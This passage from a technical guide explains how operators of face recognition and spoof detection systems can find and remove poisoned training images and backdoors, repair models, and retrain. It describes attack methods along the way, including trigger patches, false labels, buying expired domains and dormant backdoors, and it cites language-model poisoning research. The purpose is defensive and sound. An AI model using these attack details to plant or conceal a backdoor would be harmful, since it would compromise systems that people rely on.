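The quickest check compares the hash of every training image with its hash in an older copy that the operator trusts. If the poisoned images entered in March, as in the earlier example, comparing the February and April versions lists every image added or replaced in between. The operator should compare the labels as well, because some attacks change only the labels. This check misses any poisoned images that were already in the supplier's first delivery.

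The operator can then trace each suspicious image to its supplier, upload account and labelling contractor. One confirmed poisoned image makes the rest of its batch suspect, and discarding a batch of 50,000 images often takes less work than searching it. For images collected from the web, the supplier is whoever controls the website now. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains listed in it.

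Counting the images under each person's name takes almost no effort. Suppose a training set contains 5,000,000 images of 80,000 people, an average of about 62 each. Le Roux and colleagues' main attack with false labels used photos of various people, all labeled with one person's name. If 5,000 such photos entered this set, that name would have about 80 times as many images as the average. Le Roux and colleagues recommend limiting the number of images per person, which would remove most of this poison even if nobody noticed it.

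An attacker may also make poisoned images by altering images already in the set, which leaves near-duplicates in the data. A perceptual hash finds these pairs because, unlike a cryptographic hash, it stays almost the same after small edits. Subtracting one image from the other may then reveal the trigger.

Finally, the operator can look for identities whose images do not resemble one another. A program computes an embedding for each image and flags any that are far from the others under the same name. The embeddings should come from an independent model, because a backdoored one could make the false photos seem to belong together.

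Comparing faces with names does not reveal clean-label poisoning, in which every name is correct. But the evidence that this attack works on face recognition is weak. Le Roux and colleagues used it to poison MobileFaceNet with a small patch. When two different people wore the patch and their images passed the spoof detector, the model matched them only 4.1% of the time, and the survival rate in the complete system was 0.8%. With stripes instead of the patch, the model matched 92% of such pairs, but in another test a recognition model without a backdoor already matched about 90% of striped faces.

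### Honest mistakes that look like poisoning

Large face datasets contain many accidental labeling errors. A web search for a person's name also returns photos of relatives, colleagues and namesakes, and automatic cropping can pick the wrong face from a group photo.

| Sign | Honest explanation | What makes poisoning more likely |
|---|---|---|
| One name covers several different faces | The search results mixed up people | The misplaced faces share an object or pattern |
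| The same photo appears under two names | It shows two people, and the cropping program chose the wrong one | One copy has an altered area |
| One person has far more images than others | The person is famous, or the images are frames from a video | Most of the extra images came from one contributor in a short time |
| Many labels changed between versions | A contractor corrected old errors | The changes all lead to the same name |

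If 2% of the labels in the illustrative dataset are accidental errors, it contains 100,000 mislabeled images in addition to the 5,000 poisoned ones. Even a perfect check for mismatched faces would flag all 105,000, and fewer than 5% of them would be poisoned.

The operator doesn't need to separate planted photos from honest mistakes to clean the training set, because a photo under the wrong name harms training either way. The distinction matters when deciding whether to trust the rest of a supplier's images. Honest mistakes average little more than one per person in this example, so a cluster of mislabeled photos under one name or from one account deserves investigation.

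Networks also learn mislabelled and poisoned images at different stages of training. A network usually learns a mislabelled photo late, because the face doesn't match the others under that name, but tends to learn poisoned images early, because the trigger always appears with the same label. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) note in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, however, that earlier defences treated poison as a kind of label error.

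Human reviewers can recognise a sticky note but often miss subtle changes. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had small alterations and correct labels.

### Detecting poison from a model's features

Each layer of a neural network converts an image into a list of numbers called features. The embedding is one such list, from near the end of the network. To search for poisoned images, an engineer trains a model on the suspect dataset but does not deploy it, then examines the features the model computes for each training image. If the model learns the backdoor, images with the trigger tend to share unusual features, which helps the engineer find them.

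Activation clustering, an older method, splits the images of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. In the illustration, the suspicious identity has 5,000 poisoned images and about 62 honest ones, so the method would flag the honest ones. It can also fail when differences in pose or lighting are larger than the effect of the trigger.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with Semantic Counterfactual Residualization, which first subtracts whatever verified clean images can explain. The method needs a clean reference set, with 30 images per class by default. In face recognition, a class would be one person.

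SCR begins by rebuilding the features of each inspected image as a weighted mixture of the clean references from the same class. If h is the image's feature list and h₁, h₂ and so on are those of the references, the program chooses weights α that minimise

|h − Σ αⱼhⱼ|² + λ Σ αⱼ²

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term, whose strength depends on λ, discourages the program from relying on a single reference. Subtracting the mixture from h leaves a remainder, r.

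A made-up example with two features shows why this helps, ignoring the second term for simplicity. Suppose the clean references for a class are (2, 0) and (6, 0), and two poisoned images have features (3, 3) and (5, 3). The best mixtures of the references are (3, 0) and (5, 0), so both remainders are (0, 3). Although the two images have different features, both are shifted away from the clean references in the same direction.

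A large remainder alone is weak evidence, because an honest photo may show a pose that none of the references covers. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many images in a class. It fits two groups to the remainders, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u, and estimates the size and direction of u. It then measures the strength of the shift as U = |u|/√d, where d is the number of features, and compares the classes using

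Z = (U − median of U) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a class from the median. Only classes with Z above 10 go on to the last step.

There, each image receives a score for how far its remainder extends in the direction of u. The program scores the clean references in the same way, rebuilding each one from the others, and sets the cut-off at

mean + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/m)

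Here m is the number of references, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty of small samples. The paper's cut-off is meant to flag about 1% of clean images. With 30 references, it is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it would be about eight standard deviations above, and many poisoned images would fall below it.

### What SCR achieved on general images

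Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. On average, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. It found at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every attack. On each dataset, all eight competing methods found less than 80% of the poisoned images in at least one attack. SCR flagged no images in the three original, unpoisoned datasets.

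The researchers then removed the flagged images and trained new models from scratch. For comparison, they trained others after removing the same number of images from each class at random.

| Dataset | ASR after random removal | ASR after SCR | Accuracy after SCR | Accuracy with no poison at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 0.1% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
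| Tiny ImageNet | 59.6% | 0.1% | 63.1% | 63.0% |

The comparison shows that the backdoor did not disappear merely because the training set was smaller. Every step of the method was also necessary. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt each image from only its nearest reference, SCR found 18% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and none on the other datasets. When they skipped screening the classes, SCR wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

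A low average false-alarm rate can hide a heavy loss in the attacked class. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR wrongly flagged about 230 clean images, or 0.23%. Each class has 500 images, so if all the false alarms fell in the attacked class, it lost nearly half of its clean images. Such a loss would matter less in face recognition, because most people in the training set will never use the system.

### Can operators use SCR on faces?

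SCR has not yet been shown to work on face datasets, and the number of reference images it needs is an obstacle. At 30 images for each of 80,000 people, the operator would need 2,400,000 verified images, nearly half of the illustrative dataset. Checking them at one minute each would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of work for one person.

It would take less work to verify references only for identities that the earlier checks flagged as suspicious. For example, 500 suspicious identities and 500 randomly chosen ones for comparison would require 30,000 verified images and 500 hours. This adaptation is untested, and it would miss poisoned images under any name that the earlier checks had not flagged.

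The screening step also assumes that the attacker chose one target class. That fits the main attack on recognition models, in which all the false labels name one person. It may not fit a dataset with 80,000 classes and many accidental labeling errors, because two people mixed up under one name would also produce a shared shift. SCR might then flag hundreds of identities that were not poisoned, although losing some of those images would do the model little harm.

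Spoof detectors have the opposite problem. They have only two classes, "live" and "spoof", so 60 references would be enough, but both classes are equally far from the median. Z can therefore never exceed 1, and SCR as published would flag nothing. The operator could skip the screening and examine only the "live" class, since that is the label an attacker wants. But if that class is clean, the method might discard about half of it.

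### Using confirmed poison as a reference

After an attack, investigators may already have found a few poisoned images. SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses these together with a small clean reference set. In its main test on CIFAR-10, it needed only 22 verified images: 20 clean ones, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

The features come from a separate network trained on CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence them. For every other training image, SAGE takes a weighted vote among the verified images, giving much more weight to those with similar features:

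estimated chance of poison = total weight of poisoned references / total weight of all references

The program removes the image if the result is at least 0.5, so in the test the two poisoned references had to outweigh all twenty clean ones.

Against three attacks that need no trigger, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 while discarding 1.5% to 2% of the dataset. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the success rate from 30% to 10%.

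The results for backdoors were less reassuring. SAGE reduced the attack success rate of four clean-label backdoors from 90–94% to 13–46%. Even a 13% success rate is too high for an operator to return a door-control system to service. These four attacks differ from those used to test SCR, so the figures do not establish which method is better.

SAGE needs far less checking than SCR, but it does not transfer easily to faces either. Two clean images for each of 80,000 people would still add up to 160,000 clean references, and two poisoned references would have to outweigh them all. Comparing each image only with references of the same person might avoid this, but the modified method would need to be tested again.

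Han and colleagues found that covering the classes evenly matters more than the number of clean references. When they chose references at random instead of evenly across classes, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. They also cite research on five defences that failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean references were poisoned. Operators should therefore take their own reference photos under supervision where they can, rather than select them from the suspect dataset by eye.

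### Early identity pruning

Le Roux and colleagues tested early identity pruning, a defence designed for face recognition that needs no clean references. It relies on their observation that a model trained from scratch learns the poisoned identity faster than the others.

The program records how often the model predicts each identity correctly. After 500 batches of training images, it removes the best-predicted identity and all its images, then resets the counts. It repeats this every 500 batches until ten identities are gone. With 1,024 images per batch, that takes about one pass through a dataset of five million. The published algorithm contains "arg min", which would remove the worst-predicted identity, but the accompanying text and the logic of the defence both require removing the best-predicted one.

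The defence worked on all five recognition models in the study. The attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, and the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones. Removing ten identities to get rid of one poisoned identity also discards nine clean ones, a trivial loss in a set of 80,000 people. The operator should still inspect all ten, since the poisoned one may help identify a contributor who supplied other images.

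The method can make at most ten removals. Even without poisoning, a model might learn a person quickly because that person's photos are nearly identical, and several such people could use up the removals before the program reaches the poisoned identity. Le Roux and colleagues also suggest that models learn simple patterns, such as a small patch, faster than the fine detail of faces, so a more complex trigger might not stand out.

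Poisoned images are even harder to find when they are spread across many names. Le Roux and colleagues randomly shuffled the names on poisoned photos to try to create a backdoor that needs no accomplice. The attempt largely failed, but when tested alone, the models still matched two different people in 95% to 100% of cases if both wore the trigger. Such a backdoor doesn't come from any single identity, so early identity pruning and SCR's screening are both unlikely to find it.

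Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, applies the same idea to individual images, so it doesn't require one identity to stand out. It trains a model briefly and selects the half of the images with the lowest loss, where

loss = C × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an image's label, and C is a constant. A second model then trains on this half and unlearns the rest, which makes it better at recognising poisoned images and worse at everything else. Over repeated rounds, poisoned images make up a growing share of those it still classifies easily. A final comparison with an earlier version of the model recovers some of the clean images from the attacked class.

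HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% against six attacks on general images, but in most of those tests 10% of the training images were poisoned. If only 0.1% were poisoned, the easiest half of the dataset would still be at least 99.8% clean, and the second model might never specialise in the poisoned images.

### How much poison cleaning leaves behind

Suppose that a method performs on the illustrative face dataset as SCR did on general images, finding 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flagging 2% of the clean images. There are 5,000 poisoned images and 4,995,000 clean ones:

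5,000 × 0.005 = 25 poisoned images remain

4,995,000 × 0.02 = 99,900 clean images discarded

Only 4.7% of the discarded images are poisoned, so the operator should quarantine all the discarded images rather than delete them. Investigators may need the poisoned ones, and some of the clean ones may be worth recovering. The operator should also check whose photos the method discarded. A loss of 2% hardly matters if it is spread evenly, but if the method often mistakes headscarves for triggers, for example, the new model could be less accurate for people who wear them.

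The 25 remaining poisoned images matter only if they are enough to plant a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues tested progressively lower poisoning rates on MobileFaceNet. At 0.05%, the attack success rate was still above 99%, but at 0.01% it was no more than about 4%. They think the backdoor failed because too many training batches contained no poisoned image, so the model lost its response to the trigger between poisoned batches. The 25 images make up about 0.0005% of the cleaned dataset, one-twentieth of the rate at which the attack failed.

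On those figures, finding about 90% of the poison would be enough in this example, since it would leave about 500 poisoned images. Finding half, as SAGE did on Tiny ImageNet, would leave about 2,500, and the backdoor would still work. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that when only part of the poison is known, a model retrained on the remaining data can learn the trigger again. The experiment covered only one small patch on one model, so the safe limit may be lower for other triggers, models and batch sizes.

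### Repairing the model without full retraining

Operators may want to repair the existing model instead, especially if a supplier won't provide the training images. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images in the hope that the model stops responding to the trigger. Pruning removes units of the network that seem to serve the backdoor, often those that stay inactive on clean images. Machine unlearning adjusts the weights to cancel the influence of particular training images. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the ideal result is a model equivalent to one retrained without those images, but most methods only approximate this to save computing time.

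Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, developed a form of fine-tuning that needs only a small set of clean images. For each class k, their program looks for the smallest shift s that would move every clean embedding into that class. It minimises

½|s|², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0

for every clean embedding xᵢ and every other class j, where w stands for the weights of a class in the network's last layer. A backdoor creates a shortcut into the attacker's class, so an unusually small shift points to that class. The program then fine-tunes the model until it classifies the shifted embeddings correctly.

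Iwahana and colleagues report better results than existing repairs on three general image datasets. Their proof that a suitable shift exists requires the number of classes minus one to be smaller than the number of values in an embedding. A recognition model with 80,000 identities and 512 values per embedding is far from meeting this condition, so the method may still work there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A spoof detector with two classes meets the condition easily, and the operator already knows that the attacker's class is "live".

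A backdoor can survive repair even when the ASR is low. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took models repaired with three leading methods and trained them for a few more epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned images. In most cases the ASR rose above 80%. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training, so the repaired models must have kept traces of theirs. Zhu and colleagues report that models repaired with their own method resist this reactivation.

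A repaired model may tolerate less leftover poison than a new one. If a supplier later fine-tunes it on accepted sessions and a few of those show the trigger, the backdoor may return. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports this effect in a different kind of model, which processes both images and text. After repair by pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose more slowly after a new repair that removes whole directions from the model's weights.

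Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. In tests on a text search model, *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found that the backdoor survived up to 30 epochs of clean fine-tuning, even after 30% of the weights were pruned. Depending on the dataset, a gap of 23 to 30 percentage points remained between the model's performance on normal queries and on those with the trigger. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and then completely unlearned it, hoping this would remove the first as well, but the first remained.

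Pruning can damage the model before it removes the backdoor. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), the attack success rate fell only after so many units had been pruned that normal accuracy collapsed too.

Machine unlearning has similar weaknesses. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) cites a paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues titled *Machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks*. Schoepf had more encouraging results with a method that uses a partial list of poisoned images to unlearn a trigger. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

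Unlearning can activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack in which some training images keep the backdoor dormant, so the model passes its tests. The trigger starts to work once the model unlearns those images. Operators should therefore retest a model after unlearning a contributor's images, whether they did so to repair the model or because the contributor asked for the images to be deleted.

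None of these repair studies tested a face recognition model that compares embeddings. An operator without the training data may still have to use a repaired model for a few weeks while waiting for a replacement. The restrictions on high-risk decisions and on training with recent sessions should stay in place until the replacement arrives.

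## Retraining on an enriched version of the same dataset

A repaired model is usually a stopgap. The simplest way to train its replacement is to keep the cleaned dataset and add images to it. Operators either add people and conditions to the recognition model's data to reduce its errors on ordinary faces, or add examples of a new spoof to the spoof detector's data so that it catches that spoof next time. Each addition helps only one of the two models, so adding pictures of silicone masks will not help a recognition model tell two sisters apart.

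### Adding people and conditions to the recognition model's data

Recognition models make more errors on some groups than on others. In the NIST results that Grother reported, pairs of young men born in Ghana produced false matches about 15 times as often as pairs born in Poland. A likely cause is that the training set contains too few people from the affected group for the model to learn to tell them apart reliably.

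The right images to add depend on which error the operator wants to reduce. To lower the false match rate (FMR) within a group, the dataset needs many different people from that group. To lower the false non-match rate (FNMR) in poor light, it needs several photos of each person, some in good light and some in bad. For example, 10,000 new photos contain 45,000 pairs showing the same person if there are ten photos each of 1,000 people, but if each photo is of a different person, they contain no examples of how a face changes between pictures.

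Some of the people being added may already be in the dataset under another name, which would train the model to treat photos of the same person as different people. Reviewers can use an independent model to check for such overlaps before training. Comparing 10,000 new people with the 80,000 in the illustrative dataset takes 800 million comparisons, so at an FMR of 1 in a million, reviewers should expect about 800 false matches.

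This kind of enrichment is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Grother's figures identify a weakness but don't show how much additional images reduce it. Le Roux and colleagues trained all their recognition models on the same dataset, MS1MV2, so their results don't show the effect of adding images. An operator should therefore run a trial with a tenth of the planned images before paying for the rest.

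### Adding a new spoof to the detector's data

Spoof detectors can catch some attacks that were absent from their training data, but their accuracy varies widely by kind of attack. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested a detector on fourteen kinds of attack, each time leaving the tested kind out of training. The average half total error rate (HTER), the mean of APCER and BPCER, was 3.36%. The error was 0.19% for seven kinds, including silicone masks and printed photos, but 9.22% for replayed videos and 12.49% for make-up that obscures the wearer's identity.

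Detectors with extra sensors can still miss unfamiliar attacks or reject real faces. *FMA-Net* (2026), which combines several kinds of camera image, had an average error of 3.17% on nine kinds of attack left out of its training.

A newly invented attack is a more realistic test. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, bought 28 stretchable masks printed with faces from an online shop and filmed 25 people wearing them. They tested five existing detectors, none of which had been trained on such masks. The equal error rate, at which APCER and BPCER are the same, ranged from 1.95% to 17.41% when people wore the masks over their faces and from 4.43% to 28.40% when they wore them on the backs of their heads.

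Manasa and colleagues tested four versions of each detector, trained on different combinations of public datasets. For the worst detector, the standard deviation of the results across versions was larger than their average. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector's published accuracy will hold after the training data changes. Before collecting any new data, the operator should test the current detector on the new spoof, because a slight change to the detector's threshold may be enough to catch it.

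*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* also measured the effect of adding a much larger dataset, CelebA-Spoof, to the training data. The researchers trained on three of four small datasets and tested on the fourth, first without CelebA-Spoof and then with it.

| Dataset used for testing | HTER without CelebA-Spoof | HTER with CelebA-Spoof |
|---|---|---|
| OULU-NPU | 3.89% | 2.43% |
| CASIA-MFSD | 3.33% | 0.74% |
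| Replay-Attack | 5.25% | 2.88% |
| MSU-MFSD | 2.50% | 3.33% |
| Average | 3.74% | 2.35% |

The average error fell by more than a third, but the error on the MSU-MFSD dataset rose. An operator whose cameras resembled those in MSU-MFSD would have ended up with a slightly worse detector. The researchers chose the final version of the detector using labelled images from the development portion of each test dataset, so the error on a completely unfamiliar system would probably be higher.

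A better training method can sometimes replace additional data. When the researchers trained on only two of the small datasets and tested on the other two, the average error was 5.32%. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which guides its detector with written descriptions of spoofing cues, achieved 2.46% in the same test.

Some new attacks call for an additional check instead of more training data. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) studied attackers who cover their own face and show the camera a face printed on their shirt. Many spoof detectors analyse only the cropped face, which doesn't show that it is on someone's chest. The researchers added a check of the face's position in the full picture, and it caught every attack in their database. The existing detector then handles the pictures that pass, without retraining.

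### Why clean data does not reliably drown the poison

Cleaning may miss some poisoned images, but adding enough clean ones might make them harmless. Le Roux and colleagues' experiment with lower poisoning rates gives this idea some support, since the backdoor failed at the lowest rate. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on their seven test sets and adds two calculations: the number of poisoned images at each rate in a dataset of 5,000,000, and the share of training batches that would contain at least one.

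| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in 5,000,000 | Batches with at least one | ASR across the seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (0.005) | 25,000 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% (0.001) | 5,000 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% (0.0005) | 2,500 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% (0.0001) | 500 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

A network learns from one batch at a time, adjusting its weights after each. Le Roux and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, so if β is the poisoning rate, the chance that a batch contains poison is

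1 − (1 − β)^1024

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned image, which fits Le Roux and colleagues' explanation that the model forgets the trigger between poisoned batches. A few clean batches are evidently not enough to make it forget, because at 0.05% the backdoor still worked almost perfectly even though 60% of batches contained no poisoned images. The backdoor starts to fail somewhere between 0.05% and 0.01%, and that point might change with batch size.

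The illustrative dataset contains 5,000 poisoned images among 5,000,000, a rate of 0.1%. To reach 0.01% by dilution alone, the operator would need a total of

5,000 / 0.0001 = 50,000,000 images

Suppose a dataset of 5,000,000 images contains 5,000 poisoned ones, a rate of 0.1%. To lower the rate to 0.01%, the operator could either add 45,000,000 clean images or remove about 4,500 of the poisoned ones. Adding 500,000 clean images would lower the rate only to 0.091%, which would make no practical difference. Even after doubling the dataset with clean images, the operator would still have to find and remove 4,000 poisoned images, instead of 4,500, to reach 0.01%.

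Dilution may not work even at that scale. Le Roux and colleagues used the same training set throughout, so lowering the share of poisoned images also lowered their number. The backdoor may have failed because the share was too small or because there were too few poisoned images for the model to learn from. In the second case, adding clean images would not help, because it lowers only the share.

Research on language models supports the second explanation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The smallest had 600 million weights and the largest had 13 billion, and the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens,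 or pieces of words, so its training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had minimal effect on the attack's success when the number of poisoned samples stayed the same. They also found that putting many poisoned samples in each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the trigger.

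This finding might apply to face models, because they also learn backdoors through repeated weight updates that link a trigger to a result. But the numbers clearly don't carry over. Le Roux and colleagues trained their backdoored models for 70 passes through the data, while language models usually make about one pass through most of their training text. In a dataset of 5,000,000 images, a poisoning rate of 0.01% would mean 500 poisoned images, so over 70 passes the model would process poisoned images 35,000 times in total without learning the backdoor. A recognition model must also learn to give many different faces similar embeddings, which may take more examples than learning to produce gibberish after a phrase.

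An experiment could test this directly by adding clean face images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. Until someone runs it, the operator should remove as much poison as possible before adding anything, because removal lowers both the number of poisoned images and their share.

A limit on the images per person also keeps the poisoning rate down as the dataset grows. With at most 100 images per person, an attacker who puts all the poison under one name can poison only 0.002% of a dataset of 5,000,000 images. The attacker can get around the limit by spreading the poison across many names.

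### How spoof detectors forget older attacks

The quickest way to teach a spoof detector about a new attack is to fine-tune it on the new examples alone, but this can make it worse at catching older attacks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained a detector on printed photos from OULU-NPU, then fine-tuned it on replayed videos from another dataset, SiW. Its error was then 0.13% on the replayed videos but 14.18% on the printed photos. A detector trained on both together had an error of 0.07% on the printed photos.

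Forgetting was less severe when Li and colleagues trained first on printed photos from SiW and then on replayed videos from OULU-NPU. The error on the printed photos was 3.67%, compared with zero after joint training. In both tests the dataset changed along with the attack, so some of the forgetting may concern cameras and lighting rather than printed photos. The researchers also used a single random seed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

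An operator who still has the old dataset can avoid most forgetting by training on the old and new data together, which is the strongest practical argument for enrichment. If that takes too long, the operator can mix a sample of the older images into each update. Researchers call this rehearsal or replay, which is unrelated to the replayed videos used in spoofing.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared several ways of updating detectors of AI-generated images. They added four image generators at a time, in order of release, and tested each detector on the generators it had trained on so far and on the next four. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over all updates. A score of 100% means the detector ranked every fake as more suspicious than every genuine image, and guessing would give about 50%.

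| Update method | DINOv2, known generators | DINOv2, next generators | ResNet-50, known generators | ResNet-50, next generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the old weights, using all data | 99.3% | 94.6% | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| Return to the original pretrained weights, using all data | 97.8% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Continue, using new data only | 96.2% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Continue, using new data and a shrinking sample of old data | 98.7% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 83.4% |

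When the smaller network, ResNet-50, was trained on new data alone, its score on known generators fell by almost ten points. Rehearsal recovered about three-quarters of that loss. The sample of old data shrank with each update, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original size. An operator who started with 12,000 images of one spoof would keep 6,000, then 4,000, then 3,000. This schedule suits attacks that are becoming rare, but printed photos are cheap and will remain common, so the operator should keep a fixed minimum number of printed-photo images.

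Pellegrini and colleagues studied images generated entirely by AI, not masks or printed photos, so their work is better evidence for the method than for the exact numbers. Rehearsal was less successful in some tests on manipulated faces. *Unifying Locality of KANs and Feature Drift Compensation Projection* (2025) reports that two earlier detectors that used rehearsal still had average forgetting rates of 7.01% and 11.42% after learning a series of datasets.

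Rehearsal also requires the operator to keep people's faces, which privacy law may not allow. Li and colleagues' own method stores no old images. It builds on a technique that makes important weights harder to change, by minimising

error on the new data + ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier task depends on that weight. Li and colleagues apply the penalty only to the weights that mattered most, so the rest can adapt freely. This, together with separate learned prompts for each dataset, reduced the error on the older printed photos from 14.18% to 0.84%. The penalty would be a poor choice for a detector that may contain a backdoor, since it could also preserve the backdoor's weights.

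*Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026), a method for detectors of manipulated faces, stores compact maps of the differences between real and fake faces instead of the faces themselves. Before relying on such maps, an operator should ask for evidence that nobody can reconstruct a recognisable face from them.

### Using images from the incident

Images from the attack are the most relevant examples of a new spoof, but the system's own decisions are not reliable labels for them. A reviewer should label an image "spoof" only when other evidence supports it, such as a customer confirming they were elsewhere or a mask edge visible in the full picture. A second reviewer should label the image without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Unclear images should stay out of both the spoof and genuine classes.

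The operator should keep these images in a separate store with its own access rules and copy them into a training set only after review. Images that show a trigger should never enter the recognition model's training data. Injected deepfakes should go into the deepfake detector's training data, because they lack the paper texture or screen glare that a spoof detector learns from.

Along with the confirmed spoofs, the operator should add verified genuine sessions from the same phone models and similar lighting. If all the spoofs came from one phone model in a dark room and the genuine images came from other phones in daylight, the detector may learn to reject any image from that phone model or a dark room.

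The operator must keep part of the incident material out of training to test the new detector on it. The material should be divided by attacker, mask and device, not by individual image. Manasa and colleagues took five frames from each one- or two-second video, and such frames are nearly identical. If four go into training and the fifth into the test, the detector can succeed by memorizing the video. With six masks, for example, the operator could train on four and keep every image of the other two for testing.

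If an incident leaves only a few usable images, staff can recreate the spoof with volunteers who agree to have their faces copied, and film it with several phones. Manasa and colleagues took three months to collect their images, which included more than 51,000 of attacks. Staff know the correct labels for recreated spoofs and have clear consent to use them, but these spoofs may differ from the attacker's, so the held-back incident images are still necessary.

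The operator next decides how often to use the new images in training. With 2,000 incident images and 500,000 older spoofs, the new images are only 0.4% of the spoof examples, and the detector may barely learn from them. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* handles unequal datasets by drawing equally from each source. Here, that would mean training on each incident image 250 times as often as on each older one, and the detector could memorise a handful of masks. A share of perhaps 5% or 10% is a more cautious starting point, which the operator can adjust after testing.

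Drawing more often from a small source also magnifies the effect of any poison in it. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 incident images are attacks that carry a trigger but are labelled "live". In the full set of spoofs, they would be about 0.004% of the images. If training draws half of its examples from the incident folder, they make up 0.5% of the examples the detector trains on. The operator should therefore calculate the poisoning rate from the images that training actually uses, not from the number of files.

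### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

If the old spoof detector is clean and only lacks examples of a new attack, fine-tuning on the whole enriched dataset is the sensible first choice. Pellegrini and colleagues found that continuing from the old weights gave better results than returning to the original ones, for all four networks and on both old and new generators.

Part of that advantage probably came from extra training. A detector that continues from its old weights has already trained on the older images, while a reset detector makes only one pass through the data. When Pellegrini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for four passes instead of one, its score on the next generators rose from 85.1% to 91.8%. That gain is larger than the five points it lost when they reset its weights, so a reset detector might catch up if it trained for longer. Their reset also returned the detector to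 weights pretrained on general images, which is much less drastic than starting from random weights.

After poisoning, an operator who suspects a backdoor should train from scratch on the cleaned and enriched data, because fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. Training from scratch also allows early identity pruning. If the old model started from a supplier's pretrained weights, the operator should not reuse them until someone has ruled them out as the source of the backdoor.

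Starting from a clean model offers no protection if the enriched dataset is still poisoned. Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in their recognition models by fine-tuning clean ones on poisoned images. Their fine-tuning took 70 passes through the data, about 42% fewer than the 120 they used to train a clean model from scratch. That saving is a weak reason to keep the old weights if there is any doubt about a recognition model's past.

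Fine-tuning doesn't spare the operator from recomputing the gallery and setting a new match threshold, because even a small update changes the embeddings.

### What enrichment saves and what it carries over

Enrichment works best when the operator knows the old dataset well. After years of use, the operator may know that it covers passport photos well but has few images from cheap phones, and can spend the budget on that gap. The results are also easier to interpret, because if the added images are the only difference between the old and new training runs, a change in errors on the same test probably comes from those images. The operator should repeat the training with different random seeds to check this.

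Adding images also takes less work than collecting a new dataset. Reviewing 500,000 additional images at five seconds each takes about 700 hours, while reviewing 5,000,000 new ones takes about 7,000. The operator may still have to use much of the time saved to clean the old images.

The main risk comes from poisoned samples that cleaning missed. Zhao and colleagues point out that deep networks can memorise unusual samples without losing much accuracy on normal ones, so the new model may be as compromised as the last one.

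The old dataset's imbalances also remain, though they are easier to dilute than poison. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the 80,000 people in the training set, or 1,600 people, and the operator wants to raise its share to 10%. If x is the number of people to add from that group,

(1,600 + x) / (80,000 + x) = 0.10

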